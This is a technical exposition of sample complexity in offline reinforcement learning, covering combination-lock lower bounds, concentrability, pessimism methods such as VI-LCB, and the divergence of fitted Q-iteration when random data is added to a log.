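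How much data convergence takes is a separate matter, and in tasks with many steps the answer can be absurdly large.

### A chain of twenty steps

One example is a task with 20 steps and two actions at each step. At the first 19 steps, the right action leads to the next step and the wrong one ends the episode with no reward. At step 20, either action ends the episode, and the right action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the wrong one. Otherwise the reward is 0. The behaviour policy picks the wrong action with probability $p$ at every step.

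An episode contains 20 right actions with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. It contains the wrong action at step 20 with probability $(1-p)^{19}p$, because the first 19 actions must be right for the episode to get there. FQI has to compare the two average outcomes at that step. With the formula from the two-action example, the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{(1-p)^{20}}+\frac{1}{(1-p)^{19}p}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p\,(1-p)^{20}},$$

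where $\sigma^2 = 0.55\times 0.45$. For a 98% chance of choosing correctly, the standard error must be about half the true difference of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes this takes.

| Error rate $p$ | Episodes with 20 right actions | Episodes with the wrong action at step 20 | Episodes FQI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.1% | 101,000 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 0.8% | 12,000 |
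| 0.05 | 36% | 1.9% | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.4% | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 414,000 |
| 0.5 | one in a million | one in a million | 208 million |

With too little noise, nearly every episode reaches step 20, but almost none takes the wrong action there. With too much, episodes end before they get that far. The wrong action at step 20 appears most often at $p=1/20$, in 1.9% of episodes. In a chain of $H$ steps, the wrong action at the last step appears most often when the error rate is about $1/H$, or one mistake per episode. Reducing the noise from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the data needed by 18, but increasing it to 50% multiplies it by about 38,000.

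Most of the mistakes in these logs add no useful information, because each action in the first 19 steps has a fixed outcome and needs to be recorded only once. A behaviour policy that made no mistakes until step 20 and then chose between the two actions with equal probability would need only about 400 episodes. But collecting data that way requires already knowing the right actions for the first 19 steps.

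### When nobody knows the right actions

In the chain, a low error rate works well because the behaviour policy already favours the right actions. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens without that advantage. Someone must fix a behaviour policy before seeing any data from the task, and nobody may adjust it later. They proved that even the best such policy needs a number of episodes of order

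$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state and $H$ the horizon. The learned policy's suboptimality must be below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof uses a combination lock, an older test problem much like the chain. For any behaviour policy, an adversary can build a lock in which the right action in each state is the one the policy chooses least often. The policy chooses that action with probability at most $1/A$, and all other actions lead to a dead end. The probability of opening a lock of $H$ steps in one episode is therefore at most $A^{-H}$.

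The adversary then prepares two versions of the lock that differ only in the average reward for opening it, which is $2\varepsilon$ in one and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other. The reward has noise of variance 1 in both. Only episodes that open the lock therefore help to tell the versions apart. A learner that can't tell them apart will fail in one of them, because it should open the first lock and leave the second closed.

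Information theory makes this precise. The relative entropy between two distributions measures how easily data can distinguish them. One opened lock contributes $8\varepsilon^2$, so $m$ episodes contribute at most $8m\varepsilon^2/A^H$ on average. By a standard inequality, the learner then fails in at least one version with probability at least

$$\tfrac14\exp\!\left(-\frac{8m\varepsilon^2}{A^H}\right).$$

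To reduce this below $\delta$, the learner needs more than $A^H\ln(1/(4\delta))/(8\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. For $H=20$ steps, $A=2$ actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 21 million episodes.

Choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best guarantee, because any preference makes some action rarer and the adversary can exploit that. If the behaviour policy takes one action 90% of the time in every state, the adversary can build a 20-step lock that requires the other action at every step and so opens on average once in $10^{20}$ episodes. A strong preference helps when it favours the right actions, which is why a 5% error rate needed far less data than coin flips in the chain.

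The exponent contains the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$ because a lock with $H$ different steps needs $H$ states and a dead end. Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound with nearly the same exponent for the plug-in method on uniformly random data. They conclude that learning is tractable if either the horizon or the number of states is fixed.

For tasks with at least as many states as steps, the argument is that random actions reproduce any policy's path of $t$ actions with probability at least $A^{-t}$. For long tasks with few states, the proof treats random actions as equivalent to picking one of the $A^S$ deterministic policies at random and following it throughout. The two differ once an episode returns to a state, because the random policy draws a new action on each visit.

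Suppose the right action advances to the next state with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise changes nothing, while the wrong action ends the episode. A policy that always takes the right action eventually gets through. A policy that chooses between the two actions uniformly at random gets through one such state in about one in 1,000 episodes, and through ten in a row in about one in $10^{30}$ episodes, although ten states with two actions each allow only 1,024 deterministic policies. Having few states is therefore weaker protection than the formula suggests.

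### Free sampling and active collection

The number of transitions needed is exponential because each state has to be reached by following the behaviour policy. If a simulator can start in any state and try any action, the number falls to about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. Xiao and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for discounted problems, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. In the 20-step chain, 200 samples of each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 8,000 transitions, would be enough.

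A learner that can change its behaviour as data come in does about as well without a simulator as with one. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for this active setting. Doubling the chain from 20 to 40 steps doubles $S$ and multiplies $H^3$ by 8, so this rate grows 16-fold, whereas the requirement for a fixed behaviour policy grows about a million-fold.

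In the chain, if an action ends the episode early, an active learner takes the other action at that step next time. It therefore loses at most 19 episodes before it can reach step 20, and then needs about 400 more to compare the two final actions. Completely random logging needs 208 million episodes. The active learner also uses random or unfamiliar actions, but it stops repeating those that end the episode early.

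Xiao and colleagues showed that no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case for tasks that have no fixed end or discounting and are judged by average reward per step. A good policy may depend on an arbitrarily rare outcome, because it can keep trying for that outcome without the delay reducing its long-run average reward.

### A good starting policy may not help

Xiao and colleagues proved that logging the decisions of a nearly optimal policy doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Even if the behaviour policy is known to be within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal can take exponentially many episodes.

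The combination lock shows why. Opening it adds only $2\varepsilon$ to a policy's value, so a policy that never opens it is within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal, even though it visits almost none of the states that the optimal policy visits. To halve that gap, the learner has to find out what is behind the lock, and the log contains almost no data about that.

For learning from a log, overlap with the optimal policy's states and actions matters more than a high return. In the 20-step chain, a behaviour policy with a 10% error rate wins the prize in about 7% of episodes, while the optimal policy wins it in 55%. But 12% of the behaviour policy's episodes follow the optimal path to the end, and FQI can learn the optimal policy from about 8,000 episodes.

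### Covering one good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their analysis around this overlap. Their measure is the concentrability coefficient of a single policy, the optimal one. For a task with a fixed horizon it is

$$C^* = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{d^*_h(s,a)}{d^b_h(s,a)},$$

where $d^*_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the optimal policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^b_h(s,a)$ is the same probability for the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy is optimal, $C^*$ is 1.

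In the chain, the optimal policy takes the right action at step 20 in every episode, and the behaviour policy does so with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. So $C^*=(1-p)^{-20}$, which is 2.8 at $p=0.05$, 8.2 at $p=0.1$, about 1,250 at $p=0.3$ and about a million at $p=0.5$. It falls to 1 as the noise disappears. Covering every policy also requires the wrong action at step 20, and the coefficient for that rises from 53 at $p=0.05$ to over 1,000 at $p=0.001$.

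Plain FQI needs records of the alternative because it treats an average of one record the same as an average of a thousand. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates the danger with a single decision between 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the log contains one trial of each. The chance that at least one of those 999 trials succeeded is above 99.99%. Its action then has an average of 1, so a learner that picks the highest average almost always picks an action with only a 0.01 probability of reward.

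The same thing happens at step 20 of the chain when $p=0.001$. With 100 episodes, the wrong action is usually missing from the log, so its entry stays at zero and FQI chooses wrongly only about 4% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the action appears about once, and one lucky prize makes it look perfect, so the error rate rises to 23%. The rate is about 27% with 10,000 episodes and falls to 2% only at around 100,000.

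*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues) describes a two-step problem with a rare transition, in which several existing methods became less likely to find the optimal policy as the dataset grew and rare events began to appear in it. The methods recovered only when the dataset was large enough to correct the misleading averages.

### Subtracting a penalty for small counts

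Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a count-based form of pessimism called VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It assumes that the reward function is known and works backwards from the last step:

1. Count how often each action was taken in each state at this step, and estimate the transition probabilities from the frequencies.
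2. For each action, add its immediate reward to the average estimated value of the states that followed it.
3. Subtract a penalty $b_h(s,a)$, and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value at the step before.

The penalty is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,L\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{h+1})}{n}}+\frac{c\,L\,H}{n},$$

where $n$ is the count, $L$ a logarithmic factor, $c$ a constant and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{h+1})$ the variance of the next state's estimated value. It never exceeds $H$. A simpler penalty that always assumes the largest possible variance also works, but it wastes data on long tasks.

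In the example with 1,000 actions, a simple penalty of this kind at 95% confidence is 2.3 for an action with one trial and 0.02 for the action with 10,000 trials. It lowers the lucky action's estimated value from 1 to −1.3, but the good action's only from 0.99 to 0.97.

Li and colleagues proved that this method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from about

$$\frac{H^3\,S\,C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

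episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The number of actions does not appear, and neither does the coverage of any policy except the optimal one. An earlier analysis with the simpler penalty and a separate part of the data for each step had needed $H^2$ times as much.

The same paper refines the bound by capping the numerator of $C^*$ at $1/S$. For the chain, the product of $S$ and the capped coefficient is $(1-p)^{-20}$, so the formula becomes $8{,}000\,(1-p)^{-20}/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives 0.8 million episodes at $p=0.001$, 2.2 million at $p=0.05$, 6.6 million at $p=0.1$, 1 billion at $p=0.3$ and 840 billion at $p=0.5$.

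These figures are useful for comparing noise levels, but not as forecasts. They are far higher than those calculated directly for FQI because the formula must hold for every problem of this size, including those that give a reward at all 20 steps. The constants are also very uncertain. Li and colleagues call their constants for the upper and lower bounds conservative, and the two differ by a factor of more than $10^{16}$.

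The comparison between noise levels is still informative. For a pessimistic learner, the bound is lowest with no noise, whereas plain FQI did best at about 5% noise. The pessimistic learner doesn't need examples of the wrong action at step 20, because it stays with the well-documented action unless the log contains strong evidence against it. Too much noise hurts both learners, because neither can compensate for episodes that end early.

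A penalty based only on how often the behaviour policy chose an action in a given state is not enough, because the state itself may be rare in the data. At $p=0.3$, the policy takes the right action 70% of the time at every step of the chain, but only about one episode in 900 reaches step 20. Liu and colleagues found that methods that accept an action if it was chosen often enough in a given state failed on a ten-step combination lock for this reason. Their method instead requires a minimum frequency for the state and action together.

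In general, nobody can work out $C^*$ from the log. Li and colleagues give an example with $K$ episodes in which the behaviour policy takes one action with probability $1/K$. This action has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the log. If it is the better action, $C^*$ is $K$, and otherwise it is about 1, but a log without the action looks the same in both cases. VI-LCB does not need $C^*$ as an input, but without it the user can't tell whether the dataset is large enough.

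### When imitation is enough

If the log comes from a nearly optimal policy, imitation can be a good alternative to pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues compared the two on problems with one decision per episode. When there is only one state and $C^*$ is below 2, the optimal action makes up more than half the log. The probability that choosing the most common action fails then shrinks exponentially in $N$, while their guarantee for the pessimistic method improves only as $1/\sqrt N$. They also proved that no single setting of the pessimistic method's penalty is best both for this case and for logs in which good actions are rarer.

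With two or more states, the most common action is no longer safe, even if most of the log is optimal. The mistakes can be concentrated in a few states, where they outnumber the right actions. The loss from imitation can then stay at $C^*-1$ or more, however large the log is. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero at a rate of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}.$$

When the log is nearly perfect, the second term dominates and the loss falls as $1/N$, as fast as imitation learning from an expert. As the log gets worse, the rate changes smoothly to $1/\sqrt N$.

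### The dispute over the worst case

Researchers disagree about whether these results justify pessimism in general. Buckman and colleagues argue that they do, because a learner without pessimism may need data about every policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a related result for decisions with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1. For any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a problem where choosing the action with the highest average reward earns almost 0.3 less in expectation than the best action, even though the best action makes up more than 90% of the log.

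*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reached a different conclusion for the same kind of problem. It studied a family of methods that raise each average, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how uncertain it is. All of them, including the optimistic ones, are minimax optimal, meaning their worst-case loss shrinks at the best possible rate. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection* cites this result and suggests that pessimism is unlikely to have a major worst-case advantage in tasks with many steps either.

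The two sides define the worst case differently. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the log covers the best action well. A pessimistic learner can do badly when the log rarely contains the best action. Suppose the two actions at step 20 of the chain swap their chances of winning, so that the behaviour policy with $p=0.001$ nearly always takes the worse one. Plain FQI still needs about 101,000 episodes to choose correctly 98% of the time, and a learner that subtracts two standard errors from each average needs four times as many.

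Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on why some actions are rare. It keeps the learner from overvaluing mistakes that happened to turn out well when the behaviour policy is competent and its rare actions are mostly slips, but if the policy is systematically biased against good actions, pessimism makes that bias last longer. Xiao, Lee and colleagues criticise benchmark datasets for almost always coming from noisy versions of a near-optimal policy, which they call unrealistic and which favours pessimistic methods.

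Xiao, Wu and colleagues justify pessimism, but only under a different criterion. They weight each problem by how hard it is to predict the value of its best action, so a method gets less credit for doing well on problems where that value is harder to predict. Under this criterion, pessimistic methods do better than the others.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) evaluates a method by its average loss over problems drawn from a prior distribution, rather than by its worst case. The best policy is then the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest expected reward given the data. No pessimistic policy can beat it on this measure, because the greedy policy maximises the quantity that the measure averages.

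This greedy policy, however, ranks actions by their expected reward given the prior and the data, not by their raw averages. In the example with 1,000 actions, if the prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, one success in one trial gives an expected reward of 2/3, while 9,900 successes in 10,000 trials give 0.99. The greedy policy picks the right action without any penalty because the prior pulls estimates based on few trials toward 1/2. How well this works depends on how accurately the prior describes the real problems, whereas a penalty based on counts doesn't require a prior.

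In an experiment by Li and colleagues, pessimism helped even with evenly spread data. A gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on coin flips that come up heads 45% of the time, and tries to reach 50 dollars within 100 bets. The dataset contained the same number of samples for every state, action and step. The pessimistic method, VI-LCB, did better than plain value iteration at every dataset size from 54 to about 22,000, with the largest advantage on small datasets. Its loss fell with dataset size $N$ at an estimated rate of $N^{-0.502}$, very close to the theoretical $1/\sqrt N$. But the experiment used a penalty constant of 0.05, while the proof requires at least 16, so the results support a much milder pessimism than the guarantee covers.

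Pessimism helps little in the chain with coin-flip actions. Both actions at step 20 appear about equally often and have similar variances, so their penalties are nearly equal and the choice again depends on the raw averages. A pessimistic learner therefore needs roughly the same 208 million episodes as plain FQI.

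## Approximate value functions and the cost of added random data

A table needs a separate entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or the joint angles of a robot. FQI then has to fit a function with far fewer parameters than there are states, so a record from one state also changes the estimates for others. Adding accurate records to a log can therefore make the value estimates worse, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not correct them.

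### The standard guarantee

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the $n$ records are independent. The regression chooses from a finite, Bellman complete class $\mathcal F$ of functions. Krishnamurthy shows that after $k$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality of FQI's policy is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\gamma^k V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

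up to a constant factor in the first term. $C$ is the concentrability coefficient for the policy that the data cover worst. The proof has four steps.

1. Completeness puts the exact Bellman update of the previous estimate inside the class, so each round is an ordinary regression whose right answer is available. Its root-mean-square error on the data is about $\varepsilon = V_{\max}\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$.
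2. No policy visits any state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do. The same error, averaged over another policy's visits, is therefore at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$.
3. Let $E_k$ be the largest error of the estimate after round $k$ under any policy. The Bellman update shrinks the old error by $\gamma$ and the new regression adds its own, so $E_k \le \gamma E_{k-1}+\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. Over many rounds this adds up to at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)+\gamma^k V_{\max}$.
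4. At each step, the learned policy loses at most the error in its estimate for the best action plus the error for the action it takes. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies $2E_k$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Only the first term depends on $n$, and quadrupling the data halves it. Poor coverage (large $C$) and a long horizon (large $1/(1-\gamma)$) both increase the data needed for a given loss. In this bound, that amount grows in proportion to $C$ and to the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. The second term shrinks only with more rounds of computation, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it takes just under 1,000 rounds to fall below 1.

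The main attraction of the result is that it does not depend on the number of states, but it requires completeness. Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári introduced this assumption in 2008 to control how errors spread between rounds, according to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026).

The inherent Bellman error measures how badly a class violates completeness. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) defines it as the largest distance between the exact Bellman update of a function in the class and the closest function that the regression can return. If this distance is $\varepsilon_B$, the regression in step 1 can be off by $\varepsilon_B$ even with unlimited data, and the bound on the loss never falls below

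$$\frac{2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon_B=0.01$, the bound is 400, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 100. A richer function class can make $\varepsilon_B$ larger, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out.

### How errors grow from round to round

An empty guarantee does not prove that FQI fails, but the exact error formula that Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derived in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* shows when it does. They studied policy evaluation, where FQI estimates the value of a given target policy $\pi$, so the regression target contains the value of the action $\pi$ would take next instead of the maximum over all actions.

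The estimate is linear, $\hat Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features and $\theta$ a list of weights. Assume realizability, so that some $\theta^*$ gives the true Q-function of $\pi$. The error $e_t=\theta_t-\theta^*$ after round $t$ then satisfies

$$e_t=\gamma L\,e_{t-1}+b,\qquad L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))^\top .$$

The matrix $\hat\Lambda$ is the average of $\phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$ over the $N$ records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix for regularisation. The vector $b$ contains the noise in the recorded outcomes and the bias from regularisation. After $T$ rounds,

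$$e_T=(\gamma L)^T e_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma L)^t\,b .$$

More data and weaker regularisation shrink $b$, but $L$ converges to a fixed matrix that depends on the features and the mix of records. If repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ enlarges errors, they grow exponentially with the number of rounds, however large the log is.

### A log that gets worse as it grows

With one feature, $L$ is a single number, the average of $\phi\phi'$ divided by the average of $\phi^2$, where $\phi'$ is the feature's value at the next state under the target policy. The following example, which is not in the paper, adds a choice of action to the two-state problem from the first section.

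State 1 always leads to state 2, with a reward of −0.9. In state 2, the action "hold" keeps the agent there and earns 0.1, while "drop" returns it to state 1 and earns −0.95. With $\gamma=0.95$, the optimal policy always holds. The true values are 1 for state 1, 2 for "hold" and 0 for "drop". The single feature equals these values, so $\theta^*=1$ fits them exactly.

The target policy always holds. Its log consists of 20-step episodes from state 1, so 5% of the records come from state 1 and 95% are "hold". A random policy chooses either action in state 2 with equal probability and in the long run spends a third of its time on each of the three pairs. The table shows the effect of adding the random policy's records to the target policy's log, assuming unlimited data and an initial error of size 1.

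| Random records per target-policy record | Factor $\gamma L$ | Size of the error after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.016 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.045 | 6,400 |

The added records are all correct, and they improve coverage. The original log never contains "drop", so its concentrability coefficient over all policies is infinite. With two random records per target-policy record, the coefficient is at most 4.5.

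The records of state 1 cause the harm. State 1 has feature 1, but its target depends on state 2, which has feature 2, so an error of 1 in $\theta$ becomes an error of 1.9 in the target. A "hold" record instead shrinks an error of 2 to 1.9. The "hold" records dominate the target policy's log, but the random policy keeps returning to state 1, so adding its data raises the share of state 1 records.

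The added data can also change which action FQI chooses. If FQI uses the usual maximum and starts from zero, one or two random records per target-policy record make the first regression give a slightly negative $\theta$. "Hold" then looks worse than "drop", whose estimate is always 0. The next round uses 0 as the value of state 2 and gives the same $\theta$, so FQI always chooses "drop" and loses about 0.9 per step instead of earning 0.1. With half a random record per target-policy record, or none, it chooses "hold" from the first round. A three-entry table would find the right action from any sufficiently large log that contains all three pairs.

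### Coverage and distribution shift

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that each prevent this growth. One is completeness for the target policy, which means that the Bellman update of any linear function of the features is also a linear function of the features. Under this condition, $L$ cannot increase the largest prediction.

The other condition, low distribution shift, compares the features in the data with the features one step later, when the target policy chooses the next action. In every direction, the mean square of the later features must be less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the features in the data. At $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 1.02, barely above the ratio of 1 for a log that the target policy produces in steady state.

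Random actions improve coverage but increase distribution shift. In Wang and colleagues' navigation example, good coverage means that the log includes examples from many different places, while low distribution shift means that it closely resembles the target policy's own data.

A test of the formula used an artificial problem with 100 randomly drawn features, no noise and $\gamma=0.99$. The error grew exponentially when the dataset had 100 records, and still exponentially but more slowly when it had 200. Both datasets covered the whole feature space.

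### Random data in six simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues then tested whether good features prevent the problem in practice. They used six standard simulations: CartPole, which balances a pole; MountainCar, which is similar to the car on the hill; and four robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each, they trained a neural network with online reinforcement learning. They used the final policy as the target policy and the outputs of the value network's last hidden layer as the features. These features came from the same task and policy, so they should represent the policy's value well.

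Wang and colleagues started with one million samples from the target policy, added 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random trajectories, and ran FQI to evaluate the target policy. They repeated this five times and measured the error on 100 states. They also picked the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which nobody can do in a real offline problem.

In Walker2d, FQI's estimates got worse as more random data was added, even though the dataset still contained the million samples from the target policy. The other tasks generally showed the same pattern, as did tests with a second, randomly drawn set of features. Wang and colleagues report these FQI results as curves, but they give numbers for another method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), whose root-mean-square errors are shown in the table.

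| Task | Mean true value | Target data only | Plus 0.5 million random | Plus 1 million random | Plus 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

In Walker2d, the error rises from 4% to 20% of the mean value. The increase in HalfCheetah is less certain because the last figure has a standard deviation of 21 over the five repetitions.

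LSTD solves directly for the $\theta$ that another round of regression would leave unchanged, so its error is $(I-\gamma L)^{-1}b$. In the one-feature example with unlimited data, it finds the right answer for every mix except the one where $\gamma L$ is exactly 1. With finite data, it divides the noise by $1-\gamma L$, so it is very inaccurate near that mix. Its errors in the table show that random data can make the estimate worse even without repeated rounds.

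Data from weaker trained policies caused larger failures than random data. Wang and colleagues replaced the random samples with one million samples from one of four weaker policies per task, and compared FQI's error with the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one. The error was larger than the difference in 19 of the 24 cases. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine cases, including one in CartPole, where the mean value is about 90. Four of the five cases where the error did not exceed the difference were in HalfCheetah, where the policies differed most.

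### Evaluation is not policy search

These experiments tested policy evaluation, so the target policy was known in advance and FQI never had to choose an action. Anyone who wanted only the target policy's value could have discarded the random data. Wang and colleagues also note that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked, because the target policy produced at least 30% of the trajectories in every dataset.

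Someone searching for the optimal policy has neither option. The log does not mark which records the optimal policy would have produced, and the learner needs other records to find out whether different actions are better. Random data that harms the evaluation of a policy can therefore still be necessary for improving on it. A search also only needs estimates that rank actions correctly, so the Walker2d result does not show that random data would have led FQI to a worse walking policy. The one-feature example does show that random data can lead to a worse policy.

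The experiments show that features from a successful network are not automatically complete. The features tested gave accurate estimates on the target policy's own data, but not on a mixed log.

### What no algorithm can do

No algorithm is guaranteed to learn efficiently when the only assumptions are realizability and coverage of all policies. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A better algorithm than FQI can still work without completeness in some cases, as LSTD did in the one-feature example with unlimited data.

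They constructed problems with $S$ states and two actions, where the concentrability coefficient is at most 16. The learner knows that every policy's Q-function, including the optimal one, is one of two candidates. Any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records still loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in at least one of the problems. If the state is an 8-by-8 black-and-white image, $S$ is about $2\times10^{19}$ and $S^{1/3}$ is about 2.6 million, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. With completeness, the standard guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, here $\log 2$, and not on $S$.

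The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach in the actual problem. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, and when there are many states, the learner rarely has enough records of any one state to sort out the correlations. Unlike the divergence of FQI, this difficulty disappears with a large enough dataset, because the optimal policy is always identifiable with finitely many states and full coverage.

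A log from real behaviour cannot contain unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues proved a second result for data from a mixture of policies. Here the number of records must be at least about

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}.$$

The theorem's bound is much weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is only 4 at $C=64$ and doesn't reach a million until $C=640$. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient learning from real logs that cover all policies well.

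Stronger conditions on the data can also replace completeness. Krishnamurthy describes a method by Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang that needs only realizability and compares candidate functions in a tournament. The behaviour policy must give every action a minimum probability in every state, and no transition may make a next state more than $C_S$ times as likely as it is in the data. In a deterministic task, each transition leads to a single next state, so the second condition limits the task to about $C_S$ next states. The method therefore suits very noisy environments better than most games or robots.

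Keeping whole trajectories also helps, at least for policy evaluation. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) obtains completeness from whole trajectories in fixed-horizon tasks if the Q-functions of policies are linear in known features and the data cover all policies.

### When the log covers only the optimal policy

With tabular value functions, a pessimistic learner needs data that cover only the optimal policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that such coverage is not enough for general function classes that contain $Q^*$ and are Bellman complete.

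In this construction, the learner first chooses between two actions, $u$ and $v$. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the worse one to a random state in group A. States in group B lead to an end state where action $z$ gives a reward of 1. States in group A lead to an end state where $z$ gives 0, one of the actions $x$ and $y$ gives 1, and the other gives $-2$.

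The behaviour policy picks $u$ and $v$ equally often and always takes $z$ at the end, so the coefficient for the optimal policy is only 2. But the learner cannot tell from the log whether $x$ or $y$ is the bad action, so it should take $z$ at the end. The choice between $u$ and $v$ is then worth about one point. In $Q^*$, $u$ and $v$ differ by only $\Delta$, because $Q^*$ is calculated as if the learner will know which of $x$ and $y$ to take.

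The learner can find the better first action by comparing the first rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records. It can also look for two records that share an intermediate state, one showing which action led there and the other showing where it leads. If the records are separate transitions, this takes about $\sqrt S$ of them. With $\Delta=0.001$ and enough states, the learner needs on the order of a million records to do better than guessing, and a guess loses half a point on average. In the tabular problems, confusing two actions whose values differed by $\Delta$ reduced the return by only $\Delta$.

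A little action noise would solve this particular problem. The behaviour policy never makes a mistake at the end, so its data don't show whether $x$ or $y$ gives the lower reward. Because rewards at the end are deterministic, a single record of either action would be enough to tell. The learner could then earn a point at the end from either group, and a wrong first choice would reduce its return by only $\Delta$.

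Liu, Snyder and Wei conclude that offline learning involves two separate difficulties, narrowing down the possible Q-functions and then choosing a policy that is safe for all that remain. Common forms of pessimism can fail at the second. Suppose two candidate Q-functions remain for a single decision. In one, $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0; in the other, $x$ is worth 0.49 and $y$ 0.51. A learner that adopts the candidate with the lower best value picks $y$ and may lose 1. A learner that compares the worst case of each action picks $x$ and loses at most 0.02.

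They also identify conditions that make the choice manageable, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The following table combines the known results they survey with their own. "Efficiently" means that the number of records needed does not grow with the number of states.

| The function class contains | The data cover | Further condition | Can some algorithm learn efficiently? |
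|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | all policies | Bellman completeness | Yes, for example FQI |
| the Q-function of every policy | all policies | none | No |
| $Q^*$ | every action and every transition well | none | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | the optimal policy | Bellman completeness | No in general, yes for linear classes |
| the Q-function of every policy | one good policy | Bellman completeness | Yes |

Bellman completeness does not remove the need for data about the relevant actions either. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* describes problems that can be told apart only with records of actions close to the right one, and the function class is Bellman complete even in those problems.

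### Reweighting the log

If the mix of records causes the divergence, reweighting the records in the regression can remove it. In the one-feature example, weighting the mixed log so that state 1 counts for 5% and "hold" for 95% returns the factor $\gamma L$ to 0.962.

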